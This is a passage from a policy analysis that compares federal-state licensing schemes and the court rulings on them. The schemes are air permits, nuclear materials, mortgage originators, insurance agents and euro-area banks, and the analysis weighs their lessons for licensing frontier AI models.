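Existing state permits remain in force. The EPA enforces them, collects the fees and gradually replaces them with federal permits. Plants that never received a state permit have a year to apply to the EPA, which can spread its decisions over three years. When the state later wins approval for a repaired program, the EPA stops issuing permits, but federal permits already issued stay in force until the state replaces them.

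A plant owner therefore deals with a different office after a takeover but still has a valid permit. If permits lapsed, the threat of a takeover would be much harder to use, because punishing a state would shut down its industry.

### Federal control over a single permit

The EPA can block a single permit without rejecting the state's whole program. The state sends it every application and every proposed permit for a major source, and the EPA has 45 days to object in writing. If it objects, the state can't issue the permit as it stands. The state has 90 days to submit a revised version, and if it doesn't, the EPA issues or denies the permit itself.

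The permitting state must also notify any adjoining state whose air the plant may affect and any state within 50 miles of the plant. These states can recommend changes but cannot veto the permit. If the permitting state rejects a recommendation, it must explain why in writing, and the EPA sees the explanation.

If the EPA doesn't object, any member of the public has 60 days to petition it to do so. The petition must generally rest on objections that somebody raised during the state's comment period, which lasts at least 30 days. The EPA then has 60 days to answer, and it must object if the petitioner shows that the permit violates the act. If the EPA denies the petition, the petitioner can go to court.

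The May memo *Guidance on Streamlining Title V Operating Permit Reviews* (Szabo, 2026) gives example dates for a proposed permit that reaches the EPA on April 10, 2026. The 45th day of the review period is Memorial Day, so the period ends on May 26. The petition period then runs to July 27. If somebody petitions on the last day, the EPA's answer is due by September 25, more than five months after it received the permit.

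The plant may not have to wait that long. The state can issue the permit once the EPA's review ends without an objection, and a petition doesn't suspend it. If the EPA later agrees with the petitioner, it must modify, terminate or revoke the permit.

Szabo encouraged the regional offices to move faster. The EPA can tell a state early that it won't object, and the state can then issue the permit without waiting for day 45. The EPA can also review the permit during the public comment period, but it has to restart its review if the public raises significant objections. The public keeps its full petition period in either case.

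Szabo wrote in the same memo that the EPA's regions may choose not to review every permit thoroughly, and that they can promptly clear one they don't intend to review at all. The EPA's silence doesn't mean that it has found the permit lawful. A federal agency that can veto every license might still leave most of them unread.

The EPA can also reopen an existing permit. If it finds cause to revoke or change the permit, the state has 90 days to propose what to do, and the EPA can add another 90 if the plant must supply more information. The EPA then reviews the proposal, and the state has 90 days to resolve any objection before the EPA can act alone. With the extension and a 45-day review, the process could take more than ten months. An approved state must also have the power to immediately stop a permit violation that presents an imminent and substantial danger, by its own order or through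 a court.

### Fees, terms and late decisions

A state must charge plants fees that cover all reasonable costs of the permit program, including permit reviews, inspections and monitoring, and it may spend the money only on that program. The original benchmark was $25 a year for each ton of regulated pollution, adjusted for inflation. At $25 a ton, a state whose plants emitted 400,000 countable tons would need to raise $10 million a year, unless it could show that less would cover its costs.

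The benchmark doesn't count carbon monoxide, or any tons above 4,000 a year of a single pollutant from a single plant. If a state's fees are inadequate, the EPA can collect its own, and a plant that refuses to pay owes a 50 percent penalty plus interest. Fees protect the permit office's budget from legislators, who would otherwise have to fund it from general taxes. They also tie the office's income to pollution, so revenue can fall as plants get cleaner even if the office has just as much work to do.

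Most permits last up to five years. The holder must apply for renewal at least six months before the permit expires. If nothing has changed, Szabo's April memo allows states to accept essentially the old application with a new date, although the public can still challenge unchanged terms.

A state normally has 18 months to decide on a complete application. Under the U.S. Code, an applicant that filed a complete application on time may keep operating without a permit until the state decides, even if the decision is late, unless the applicant caused the delay by withholding information. For renewals, state law must keep the old permit or its terms in force. This protection doesn't cover permits that a company needs before it builds or modifies a plant.

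So an understaffed office can't shut down an industry by accident, but the rule also removes some of the pressure on the office to finish permits. Congress responded by letting applicants and members of the public who commented sue in state court to force a decision. The eCFR's *Permit review by EPA and affected States* section forbids states from granting a permit automatically when a deadline passes, unless the EPA and the affected states have had their chance to review it.

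### When the rules change

The standards in a five-year permit can easily become outdated before the permit expires. If the EPA issues a new standard, the state must add it within 18 months to existing major-source permits with terms of three years or more, unless the standard takes effect after the permit expires. The law is less strict about changes at the plant. An owner can make many changes with seven days' notice and no permit revision, as long as emissions stay within the permitted limits.

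State programs also have to keep up with the EPA's rules. When the agency requires a revision, states normally have 12 months to make it, but formal approval can take much longer. The EPA (2025) approved a West Virginia revision that incorporated federal rules from June 2020. The approval took effect on October 6, 2025, more than five years later.

Complying quickly with a federal change also carries risks for states. In 2023 the EPA abolished a defense for plants that exceeded certain limits during emergencies and required states to remove it from their programs and permits. A federal appeals court ruled against the agency in September 2025, and EPA's *Rescission of Title V Emergency Affirmative Defense Rule* (2026) restored the defense in June. Any state that had already removed the defense was left with a program based on a federal rule that was no longer in force.

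### A plant that stays in one place

On paper, the scheme works because when one party fails, another has both a reason and the power to act. An applicant can sue a slow state, a resident can challenge a permit that the EPA ignored, and the EPA can issue the permit itself and charge the plant for the work. States also benefit because they keep control of decisions about local industry as long as they do the job adequately.

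Much of this depends on the plant staying in one place. Title V defines a major source partly by whether its equipment is in one contiguous area under common control. The plant's location determines which state issues the permit and which neighbors can comment. The offset and highway sanctions also apply to particular polluted areas. Even the special permit for equipment that moves between temporary sites requires the owner to give notice of each new location.

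The Clean Air Act already affects AI companies through their data centers. In May the EPA proposed letting developers build the non-emitting parts of a data center before receiving an air permit, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026). It is easy to tell which state should regulate a data center's emissions, but Title V has no rule for deciding which state should regulate a model that runs in all fifty.

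## Four other schemes: nuclear materials, mortgages, insurance agents and banks

Radioactive devices, mortgage brokers, insurance agents and banks all cross state lines, unlike power plants, so the laws that split their licensing between two levels of government had to settle who licenses whom. These laws all rely on kinds of pressure other than the air statute's scheduled sanctions, and some of their methods would suit frontier AI better than a freeze on highway money.

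### Nuclear materials: smaller hazards for the states

Section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1959, lets a governor sign an agreement with the federal regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC then stops regulating certain radioactive materials in that state, and the state takes over. Most license holders are hospitals, universities and industrial firms. Connecticut became the 40th "Agreement State" in September 2025 and took over 104 licenses, according to Nuclear News' *Connecticut signs agreement with NRC for handling of nuclear material* (2025).

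The NRC kept authority over Connecticut's two Millstone reactors. Under the U.S. Code, no agreement can give a state authority over reactors, uranium enrichment, or imports and exports. A state may license plutonium or enriched uranium only in quantities too small to sustain a chain reaction. The law thus divides authority by hazard, leaving activities that could cause a disaster to the federal government.

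The NRC can also keep control of products that may move between states. Even when it has an agreement with a state, it can bar manufacturers from transferring devices that contain radioactive material without a federal license. A frontier model could cause a disaster and reaches customers in every state, so it resembles both of the categories that Congress kept under federal control. The nuclear precedent therefore gives some support to Frazier's view that regulating frontier models is the national government's job. It is a better argument for state licensing of weaker models, or of risky local uses, than of the most capable models.

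A critical mass is also a much steadier dividing line than a computing threshold, because physics doesn't change from year to year. The NRC still has to decide which side of the line new technologies fall on. In February it proposed to regulate fusion machines under its rules for byproduct material, according to NRC's *Agreement State Communications for 2026* (2026). States may license byproduct material, so they could license fusion machines while ordinary reactors stay federal. An AI statute could similarly transfer licensing of older classes of models to the states once regulators understood them.

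Before signing an agreement, the NRC must find the state's program both adequate and compatible. Under the NRC's *Agreement State Program Policy Statement; Correction* (2017), a program is adequate if it protects people in the state at least about as well as the NRC's own program would, which requires legal powers, inspections and enough qualified staff. It is compatible if it doesn't create conflicts or gaps in the rest of the country.

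The compatibility test determines how strict a state may be on each rule. A state's basic radiation limits and transport rules must be essentially identical to the NRC's. For many other rules, the state must achieve the same objective and may be stricter, but it may not ban a practice that is in the national interest without an adequate safety or environmental reason. A state can ignore some federal rules. For AI, Congress could require states to use identical definitions and test methods, which a developer could satisfy once, but let them inspect more often or demand more detailed incident reports. That would address much of the objection to 50 standards without limiting how strict states can be on every rule.

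### Two probations and a surrender

The NRC typically reviews each Agreement State's program every four years (Dorman 2023, *Recommendation to Discontinue the Mississippi Agreement State Program's Probationary Period*). Reviewers rate the state's staffing, its progress with inspections, and the quality of its inspections, licensing and incident response. A board of senior NRC managers decides the overall rating, and an official from another Agreement State sits with them but has no vote.

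If a program is weak, the board can place it under monitoring or heightened oversight, which involves progress reports, regular calls with NRC staff and usually an improvement plan. The next step, probation, needs a vote of the NRC's commissioners. Probation mostly adds publicity, since the NRC notifies the governor and members of Congress and issues a press release. The more severe steps, suspending or terminating the agreement, also need a vote, and the state normally gets a chance to have a hearing. The law doesn't let the NRC fund state programs, so it can't withhold grants.

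Since 1980 the NRC has had a faster route for emergencies. It can suspend an agreement without a hearing if people are in immediate danger and the state has failed to contain the problem within a reasonable time. Federal control then lasts only as long as the emergency and covers only what is necessary to end it. For AI, a similar power would let federal officials step in over one dangerous model without dismantling a state's whole program. But a "reasonable time" might have to mean hours if criminals were using the model to break into hospital computer systems.

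The NRC first put a state, Georgia, on probation in August 2013, 54 years after Congress created the scheme. According to the NRC (2013), reviewers found in October 2012 that Georgia officials were slow to respond to incidents and to inspect the users of the most dangerous materials. The NRC also said that one of the reviewers' recommendations had been open since 2004. The board met in January 2013, the commissioners received its recommendation in May, and the governor got his letter in August. Probation, which consists largely of bad publicity, therefore came almost ten months after the review. The NRC (2014) lifted it a year later.

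Mississippi was the second. In 2022 reviewers rated four of six areas of its program unsatisfactory and recommended that the board find the program inadequate to protect public health. After hearing from the state, the board chose a milder rating, "adequate but needs improvement," but found the program incompatible with the NRC's. The commissioners approved probation in September 2022, three months after the board met. By the next year's review, the state had improved in five of the six areas, and probation ended in late 2023. Mississippi returned to routine oversight in July 2025, according to the NRC's *Mississippi Final IMPEP Report*.

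Both states improved, but it's hard to know how much of the improvement was due to probation. Mississippi submitted its improvement plan five weeks before the commissioners voted, and Georgia had an approved plan by the time the NRC announced its probation. The earlier reviews and closer contact with federal staff may have caused most of the improvement.

With 39 states and a review every four years, the NRC would conduct about 100 reviews in a decade, so the two probations in the decade to 2023 amount to about one for every 50 reviews. The chance of a penalty was higher for a weak program, because most reviews found nothing that called for one. Milder steps are more common. In July 2024 four states were under heightened oversight and none was on probation, according to NRC's *Enhanced Oversight Status Chart* (2024). This roughly fits Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, although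 Georgia's nine-year-old recommendation suggests that a regulator can stay at the bottom for too long.

In Idaho, the NRC took over the regulation of nuclear materials at the state's request. *Reassertion of Regulatory Authority in the State of Idaho* (Denton, 1991) traces the state program's problems to 1987, when two of its radiation specialists left. By 1991 one specialist covered about 130 licensees, roughly half the minimum staffing in the NRC's guidelines, and 50 to 60 inspections were overdue. The NRC had warned the state in July 1990 that it could not have found the program adequate if its latest visit had been a formal review. It then monitored the program weekly but didn't take it over on its own initiative.

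Governor Cecil Andrus handed the program back to the NRC by letter on March 25, 1991. He had calculated that the state would need to charge an average fee of about $1,175 to run it properly, while the NRC was charging about $531. The NRC took over on April 26. State licenses stayed valid as if the NRC had issued them, and the NRC expected to need only one or two extra technical staff, plus some temporary help with the backlog.

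That was quick and cheap because the NRC was already licensing the same kinds of users in other states. A federal AI agency would need a similar standing staff, which is one way to make a takeover threat credible. But Idaho also shows that a state may not mind a takeover. Andrus thought a well-funded state program would serve Idaho better, yet he preferred to have the federal government do the work at no cost to the state. A governor who would have to outbid AI companies for engineers may feel the same way, in which case the threat would be a weak deterrent.

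### Mortgage originators: a deadline and one registry

A mortgage originator takes applications for home loans and arranges the terms. The SAFE Act became law on July 30, 2008, during the housing crisis. It requires originators who work for banks to register through a federal system and most others to get a state license.

The U.S. Code's *Title 12* gave states one year to set up a licensing system that met federal standards, or two years if their legislature met only every other year. A state making a good-faith effort could get up to 24 more months, so the last possible deadline was July 30, 2011 for most states and July 30, 2012 for those with biennial legislatures. If a state missed its deadline, the federal government had to license originators there itself. The Department of Housing and Urban Development originally held this duty, and Congress moved it to the Consumer Financial Protection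 Bureau in 2010.

All 50 states passed licensing laws, so the federal government never had to license originators in place of a state. The short deadline probably helped, as did the wording, which required federal officials to act once they found that a state had failed to meet the conditions. But the crisis had also made it politically easy to regulate mortgage brokers, and states could meet most of the conditions by passing a law. They had to create a supervisory authority, penalize unlicensed originators, and require either financial backing from originators or a fund to compensate customers.

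Passing a licensing law does not show that a state then supervised anyone well. The federal law does require "effective supervision," and the federal duty to step in continues indefinitely, but the backup clause has no schedule of reviews like the NRC's. An AI statute could easily have the same weakness. A legislature can adopt a model bill in a few weeks, and the law will look the same whether the state has 20 engineers to enforce it or two.

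The more original part of the SAFE Act is its registry. Every state must use the Nationwide Mortgage Licensing System and Registry, which gives each originator a permanent identifying number. States must report violations and enforcement actions to it, and the public can look up an originator's employment history and any disciplinary actions. An originator who loses a license in Arizona can't start again in Nevada with a clean record. States must also give originators a way to challenge mistakes, and if the registry fails, the federal government must replace it.

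An AI registry would be useful for sharing what regulators learned about each model. Nobody would need it to identify frontier developers, because there are so few. If one state found that a developer's safeguards had failed a test, another state could see the result before it licensed the next version. The federal agency wouldn't have to wait four years for a review to see that a state had licensed three models without recording a test. But the registry would hold the weaknesses of every licensed model in one place, which would make it very attractive to hackers. Congress would probably have to keep the most sensitive results out of it.

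### Insurance agents: a threat to all the states at once

An insurance agent who sells in 30 states needs 30 licenses. Congress tried to simplify this with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which would create a national licensing body unless a majority of states changed their laws by November 12, 2002 (U.S. Code, *Title 15*, 2012).

States could comply by adopting uniform licensing standards or by adopting reciprocity, which means accepting each other's licenses. A reciprocal state had to license any agent from another reciprocal state who submitted her home-state application, proof of good standing there and a fee, and it couldn't require an exam of its own.

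The threatened body, the National Association of Registered Agents and Brokers, would have been a nonprofit corporation rather than a federal agency. Its members could have obtained a license in any state by paying that state's fees, and states could not have imposed different qualifications on them. States would still have disciplined agents and enforced their consumer-protection laws.

The threat produced results. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, acknowledges in *Modern Producer Licensing* that the act caused it to speed up work on a model licensing law. In August 2002 an NAIC working group ruled that 35 states were in "technical compliance," according to Insurance Journal (2002), when the law required only 29. The NAIC certified the 35 in September, two months before the deadline, and the national body was not set up.

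However, PropertyCasualty360's *Agency Licensing Reform Battle Is Far From Complete* (2002) reported that several of the largest states had not complied. A collective trigger makes such holdouts likely. Once 29 states had changed their laws, the others could keep their old rules without consequence, and a large state had the most to gain from doing so because agents needed access to its market.

The same trigger could fail completely for frontier AI. If 30 states with no frontier developers passed licensing laws and California did not, a majority of states would have complied, but no state would have licensed the frontier developers. Congress could instead weight states by their share of frontier developers or of training compute. The 1999 act contained a rough version of this idea for a later stage. If the national body had been created and the NAIC had failed to run it, the president could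 have taken over appointments to its board, but only if the states that still hadn't complied were a majority and accounted for at least half of the country's commercial insurance premiums.

Congress also let the NAIC decide whether the states had complied. The NAIC's members were the state regulators whose authority was at stake, so they were judging their own compliance, although a federal court could review the decision. For AI, it would be safer to have the federal agency decide. If the states' reciprocity ever lapsed, the act sensibly gave them two years to restore it before the national body was created.

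The argument over a national body continued after partial compliance. Congressional Research Service's *Insurance Agent Licensing* (2013) describes later proposals to create it, and Council of Insurance Agents & Brokers' *Insurance Producer Licensing from NARAB to Now* (2014) argues that states' requirements were still redundant and inconsistent. The council represents brokers, who have an obvious interest in fewer rules, but it agreed that the act had created some reciprocity. In 2015 Congress dropped the condition and voted to create the body.

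The air statute leaves open who should license something that crosses state lines. Under reciprocity, the home state issues the license and the other states accept it, so an AI developer would need one review instead of 50. The danger is that the developer could choose its home state. An insurance agent's home state is where the agent lives, but an AI company can move its headquarters to the state with the most lenient licensing office, and every other state would then have to accept the license. Home-state licensing therefore depends on strong federal oversight of the home state.

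### Euro-area banks: silence means yes

The European Union has that kind of check for banks. Under *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (2013), the European Central Bank (ECB) shares supervision with national regulators in the euro area.

A company that wants to open a bank applies to the regulator of the country where the bank will be established. If the application doesn't meet that country's legal conditions, the regulator rejects it without involving the ECB. Otherwise, the regulator sends the ECB a draft license. According to the rules as published by Better Regulation, a legal information service, the draft counts as adopted unless the ECB objects within ten working days. The ECB can extend that period once, by another ten.

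According to Better Regulation's *Article 78 ECB decisions on applications* (2014), the ECB must assess the application and any comments from the applicant, as well as the national regulator's conclusion. The national regulator has to send the draft at least 20 working days before its own deadline, so the ECB has time for its full review even if it takes the extension. The regulator can also propose conditions for the license, and must then check whether the bank meets them.

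A federal check modeled on the ECB's would add at most about four weeks to a state's review of an AI model, less than the 45 days the EPA has to object to an air permit. The state could always refuse a license by itself, but a bad license would have to get past both regulators. The ECB also shares responsibility for a bad license with the national regulator, because a license it doesn't object to counts as its own decision, whereas the state remains responsible for issuing an air permit when the EPA doesn't object.

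The weakness is that when the federal office is busy, a license may take effect before the office has finished checking the model. Suppose the office has one team, which needs 15 working days to check a model, and two draft licenses arrive on the same day. The team would finish the first check on day 15 and the second on day 30. Even with the extension, the second license would take effect on day 20, with the check only a third complete. If the license could not take effect without a decision, the developer would wait ten more working days. Whether the incomplete check or the delay is worse depends on the model, so Congress could reasonably let a license for a minor update take effect without a decision but require a written decision for a much more capable system.

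The ECB can also take over supervision one bank at a time. It directly supervises significant banks, generally including any with more than €30 billion in assets, and leaves the others to national regulators. But it can supervise a smaller bank itself if necessary to maintain consistently high standards. It doesn't have to find that the country's whole system has failed, and the national regulator continues to supervise its other banks. A US agency could likewise take over one developer's license without the political fight of taking over California's program.

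The ECB used this power on a Latvian bank, PNB Banka, in 2019, and the bank failed within months. The Latvian regulator then proposed that the ECB withdraw the bank's license, and on October 28 the ECB sent a draft decision to the bank's insolvency administrator, according to an EU court judgment published by italaw. Normally the ECB must consult the national regulator at least 25 working days before it plans to decide on a withdrawal, or five in urgent cases. Even five working days would be slow for a dangerous AI model, so a separate emergency order would be needed.

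Companies will also sue over which side of any line between the two levels they fall on. The German development bank Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg challenged the ECB's January 2015 decision to classify it as significant. It lost in the General Court in 2017 and in the Court of Justice in May 2019 (judgment reproduced by Lexploria). A developer slightly above a computing threshold could bring a similar case, and its model could become obsolete during four years of litigation.

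### The four side by side

| | Nuclear materials | Mortgage originators | Insurance agents | Euro-area banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who licenses** | Agreement States; the NRC keeps reactors | States; bank employees register federally | Each state, with reciprocity for agents from other states | National regulator drafts, ECB adopts |
| **Trigger for central action** | Finding of danger or noncompliance, or a governor's request | One state lacks an adequate system after 1 or 2 years | Fewer than a majority of states comply within 3 years | A draft license arrives, or a smaller bank needs closer supervision |
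| **Interim stage** | Monitoring, heightened oversight, probation | Up to 24 extra months for good-faith effort | 2 years to restore lapsed reciprocity | One extension of 10 working days |
| **Sanctions short of takeover** | Publicity and closer supervision | None in the backup clause | None | Objection to a single license |
| **Takeover** | NRC suspends or ends all or part of the agreement | Federal government licenses originators in that state | National body offers agents access to every state | ECB supervises an individual bank |
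| **Record** | Two probations by 2023; Idaho gave up its program in 1991 | All 50 states passed laws | 35 certified, 29 needed; several large states held out | ECB took over PNB Banka in 2019 |

The mortgage and insurance laws are the most encouraging evidence in this section that a conditional threat can get state legislatures to act quickly. Federal officials could check compliance with both by reading state statutes. The nuclear program instead requires states to do a job well for decades, which is closer to what an AI license would involve. In that program, the federal regulator was slow to escalate even when its own reviewers found serious problems.

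The mortgage law's trigger also suits AI better than the insurance law's because it applies to each state separately. A state that failed to act lost its licensing role even if other states had acted. Only a few states are likely to host frontier developers, so Congress should avoid a design that lets one of them rely on the others to act.

None of the three American laws requires a state to license anyone. Congress announced what would happen if the states did nothing and left the choice to them. A governor can decline to seek a nuclear agreement, in which case the NRC continues to regulate. The insurance law expressly did not require any state to adopt new licensing requirements to achieve uniformity, though the brokers' council later described the states as "required" to act.

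## Court rulings: what Congress may ask of states and developers

Such laws are also constitutional only if states are free to decline. The Supreme Court has upheld offers of this kind since 1981 and has struck down several laws that left states no real choice. The cases are a good guide to which designs are lawful but not to which ones work, because judges decide whether Congress had the power to pass a law, not whether state inspectors do their jobs.

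### Regulate or be displaced

The Court has come closest to ruling on a conditional license in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A federal strip-mining law let a state run its own permit program if the program met federal standards, and put federal regulators in charge elsewhere. Virginia coal producers, joined by the state, argued that Congress was taking over land-use decisions that the Constitution leaves to the states. The Court disagreed because no state had to enforce the standards, spend money or take part, and the federal government would do all the regulating in any state that declined. It reasoned that since Congress could have banned state mining rules outright, it could also set conditions for states that wanted to keep regulating.

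An AI statute written the same way would very probably survive in court, as long as it let a federal agency license developers in any state that declined to do so. The ruling doesn't show that the mining scheme worked, because the law was four years old and approved state programs had almost no record for the justices to examine.

In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), the Court let Congress ask a little more of states that choose to regulate. A 1978 energy law required state utility commissions to consider a list of federal standards for electricity rates, hold hearings on them and give written reasons for rejecting any. The Court upheld these requirements by five votes to four because a state could avoid them if it stopped regulating utilities. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, arguing that no state could realistically do that. Under this ruling, Congress could probably require states that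 regulate frontier models to consider new federal safety tests and publicly explain why they rejected any of them.

Ten years later O'Connor wrote the majority opinion in *New York v. United States* (1992), which set the main limit. Congress wanted states to arrange disposal of low-level radioactive waste. It offered payments to states that met deadlines, and it let states with disposal sites charge more for, and eventually refuse, waste from states that missed them. The Court upheld both incentives. It struck down a third provision that required a state that missed the final deadline to take ownership of the waste and pay for any resulting damage. A state could avoid this only by regulating as Congress instructed, and Congress had no power to impose either alternative. O'Connor was also concerned that voters would blame state officials for a decision made in Washington.

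An AI law would have the same flaw if it required any state that failed to license developers to pay for the harm those developers' models caused. The incentives the Court upheld are more useful to Congress, which could, for instance, let states with approved programs refuse to recognize licenses from states without them.

*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to officials. A federal gun law required local police chiefs and sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a national system was ready. The Court held that Congress can't conscript state or local officers, even for a small task or an important goal. So in a takeover, the federal agency could hire a state's AI engineers or pay the state for their time, but it couldn't order them to keep reviewing models. The Court left open whether Congress may require states to supply information. Making participation in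 a shared registry of test results a condition of approval would therefore be legally safer than requiring it of every state.

In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that barred states from legalizing sports betting, reasoning that ordering states not to legislate is as unconstitutional as ordering them to legislate. Under the ruling, Congress can displace state law only by regulating private parties, either by restricting them or by giving them rights.

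This matters for the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws that the House put in its 2025 budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) argues that the ban strained the limits of preemption because it would have blocked state rules whether or not they conflicted with federal law, without replacing them with other oversight. A court might still have upheld the ban if Congress had worded it as a right of developers to operate free of state rules, since the Court in *Murphy* treated airline deregulation as valid on similar grounds. Hung prefers a cooperative model, and the options he discusses include conditional preemption with federal baselines. A conditional license avoids most of the constitutional problem because it regulates developers directly, whichever government issues it.

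### How much money Congress can put at risk

Congress may pay states to do things it couldn't order them to do. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law withholding 5 percent of certain highway grants from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which allowed 19-year-olds to buy weak beer, had challenged the law. The Court said a condition must serve the general welfare, be stated clearly, relate to the purpose of the money and not require anything unconstitutional. It also said pressure could at some point become compulsion, but South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1 percent of its budget.

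In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found a condition on federal funding coercive. The Affordable Care Act required states to extend Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, to many more adults. A state that refused could lose all its existing Medicaid money, which amounted to more than 10 percent of an average state's budget. Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head" and also objected that states couldn't have foreseen the change when they joined Medicaid decades earlier. Under the Court's narrow remedy, Congress could withhold the new money from a state that refused, but not its existing Medicaid money.

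Under these two cases, for a state that spends $60 billion a year, a penalty of about $300 million is small enough to be allowed and one of about $6 billion is too large. The Court has never said where the limit lies between those amounts. Even a small penalty can fail if Congress states it vaguely or attaches it to unrelated funding.

Lower courts have upheld the Clean Air Act's sanctions. The EPA rejected Virginia's permit program, partly because state law let too few people contest permits in court, and Virginia challenged the sanctions in *Virginia v. Browner* (1996). The Fourth Circuit found the highway sanction a fair condition on federal money and reasoned that the offset sanction burdens polluters rather than the state government. The D.C. Circuit upheld the act's sanctions again in 2015, after *NFIB*.

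Highway money pays for roads, and the traffic on them pollutes the air. The money has much less to do with AI, so an AI law that copied the sanction of withholding it would invite a challenge under *Dole*. A new grant for state AI testing would be much safer, since Congress could state the condition from the start and the money would pay for the work the condition covers. But states would not already rely on a new grant, so losing it may not hurt them much.

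### The broadband condition

President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 tried to add a condition to federal broadband money without Congress. The money comes from a $42.45 billion program that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. About $21 billion will be left after construction. The order gave the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, 90 days to tell states with "onerous" AI laws that they couldn't have their share of the remainder. NTIA also had to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband projects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Non-Deployment Funds Unlikely to be Clawed Back, Experts Say* (2026). That explanation looks like an attempt to meet *Dole*'s requirement that a condition relate to the purpose of the money.

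Meeting the other requirements would be harder. The 2021 law gave states no notice that their AI laws could cost them broadband money, and states planned their spending before the condition existed. A more basic objection is that a president can't attach conditions to federal money without Congress. The Ninth Circuit ruled on that ground in 2018 against an earlier Trump order, which threatened the grants of cities that limited their help with immigration enforcement. Congress had even considered tying broadband money to state AI laws. The last Senate version of the ten-year ban applied to states that took money from a new $500 million broadband fund, but the Senate voted to remove the ban.

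House Democrats called the condition "blatantly unlawful" in a March letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). The administration's best defense may be the order's wording, which limits the condition to "the maximum extent allowed by federal law." An NTIA official said the agency would target only "a handful of states."

NTIA missed its March deadline, and in September it still had to specify which states were barred (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). At the end of that month, six senators from both parties were pressing it for guidance on the rest of the money (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). In late November, Nebraska had received about $57 million of its original $405 million and didn't know whether it would get the rest (Bamer, *Feds offer new agreement framework for states working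 with satellite providers*). Until NTIA names a state as barred, that state would have trouble convincing a court that the condition has cost it anything.

Yet the threat has had some effect. Missouri legislators hesitated over an AI liability bill in April because they feared losing $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). That would be a one-time loss of a little under 2 percent of the state's annual spending. Louisiana legislators dropped or paused four bills after hearing that the White House opposed them. Other states weren't deterred, and by June they were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). A vague threat of doubtful legality seems able to stop some bills, but a licensing scheme needs states to act, and to do that they must know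 what would satisfy the federal agency.

A state may also take the money and contest the terms. In November, California accepted its broadband funding but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). The dispute was over program conditions unrelated to AI laws, and the state's letter did not change NTIA's position. A federal AI agency should expect similar letters from states that join a license program but dislike part of its standard.

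### The federal suits against state AI laws

An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the December order also directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. On January 9, 2026, Attorney General Pam Bondi created an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge those that conflicted with the president's policy (Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations*, 2026). The listed grounds for a challenge included interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal law (Mondaq's *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*, 2026).

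In the main case, Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to block a 2024 Colorado law that required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The company argued that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to retrain its Grok model to express the state's views on fairness. It also argued that Colorado was regulating conduct far outside its borders (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026)). The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, alleging that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting some efforts to promote diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the intervention as apparently the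 first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the December order.

The court did not rule on any of these claims. Colorado's attorney general said he wouldn't enforce the law, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules for it (StateScoop (2026)). On April 27 the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) paused the case and told xAI to seek an injunction within 28 days after those rules became final. Colorado then repealed the law and replaced it with lighter disclosure rules for 2027, which gave the plaintiffs much of what they wanted. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) attributes the change to industry pressure and legal challenges. The suit remained unresolved in late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

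The department has also backed xAI against a Minnesota law that bans tools for making fake nude images and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation (Constantin (2026), *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A judge refused an injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. The judge didn't discuss whether the law was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

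In October Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, folded the litigation task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its open matters and staff (ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* (2026)). The new body mainly coordinates cases against foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its job still includes civil suits but is no longer limited to them.

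The equal protection theory would hardly apply to a frontier license, which would test whether a model can help build a weapon, not whether employers use it fairly. The interstate commerce argument is more relevant. Even without a federal statute, the Constitution limits how far one state may burden commerce in the others. California won the leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Court refused to strike down a farm-animal law merely because most of its costs fell on farmers elsewhere. A state that licensed frontier models on its own would probably cite that ruling. A state with a federally approved program would hardly need it, because Congress can authorize state rules that would otherwise burden commerce too much. This is a legal advantage of the conditional scheme for states that want to license developers.

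### Private evaluators with public power

Several designs would rely on licensed private evaluators, such as the IVOs in pending bills. The Court has distrusted private lawmaking since *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), when it struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, with the agreement of miners' representatives, set wages and hours for their competitors. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a law that let boards of coal producers propose prices, which a federal commission then approved or changed. So a private body may assist the government but can't make the final decision.

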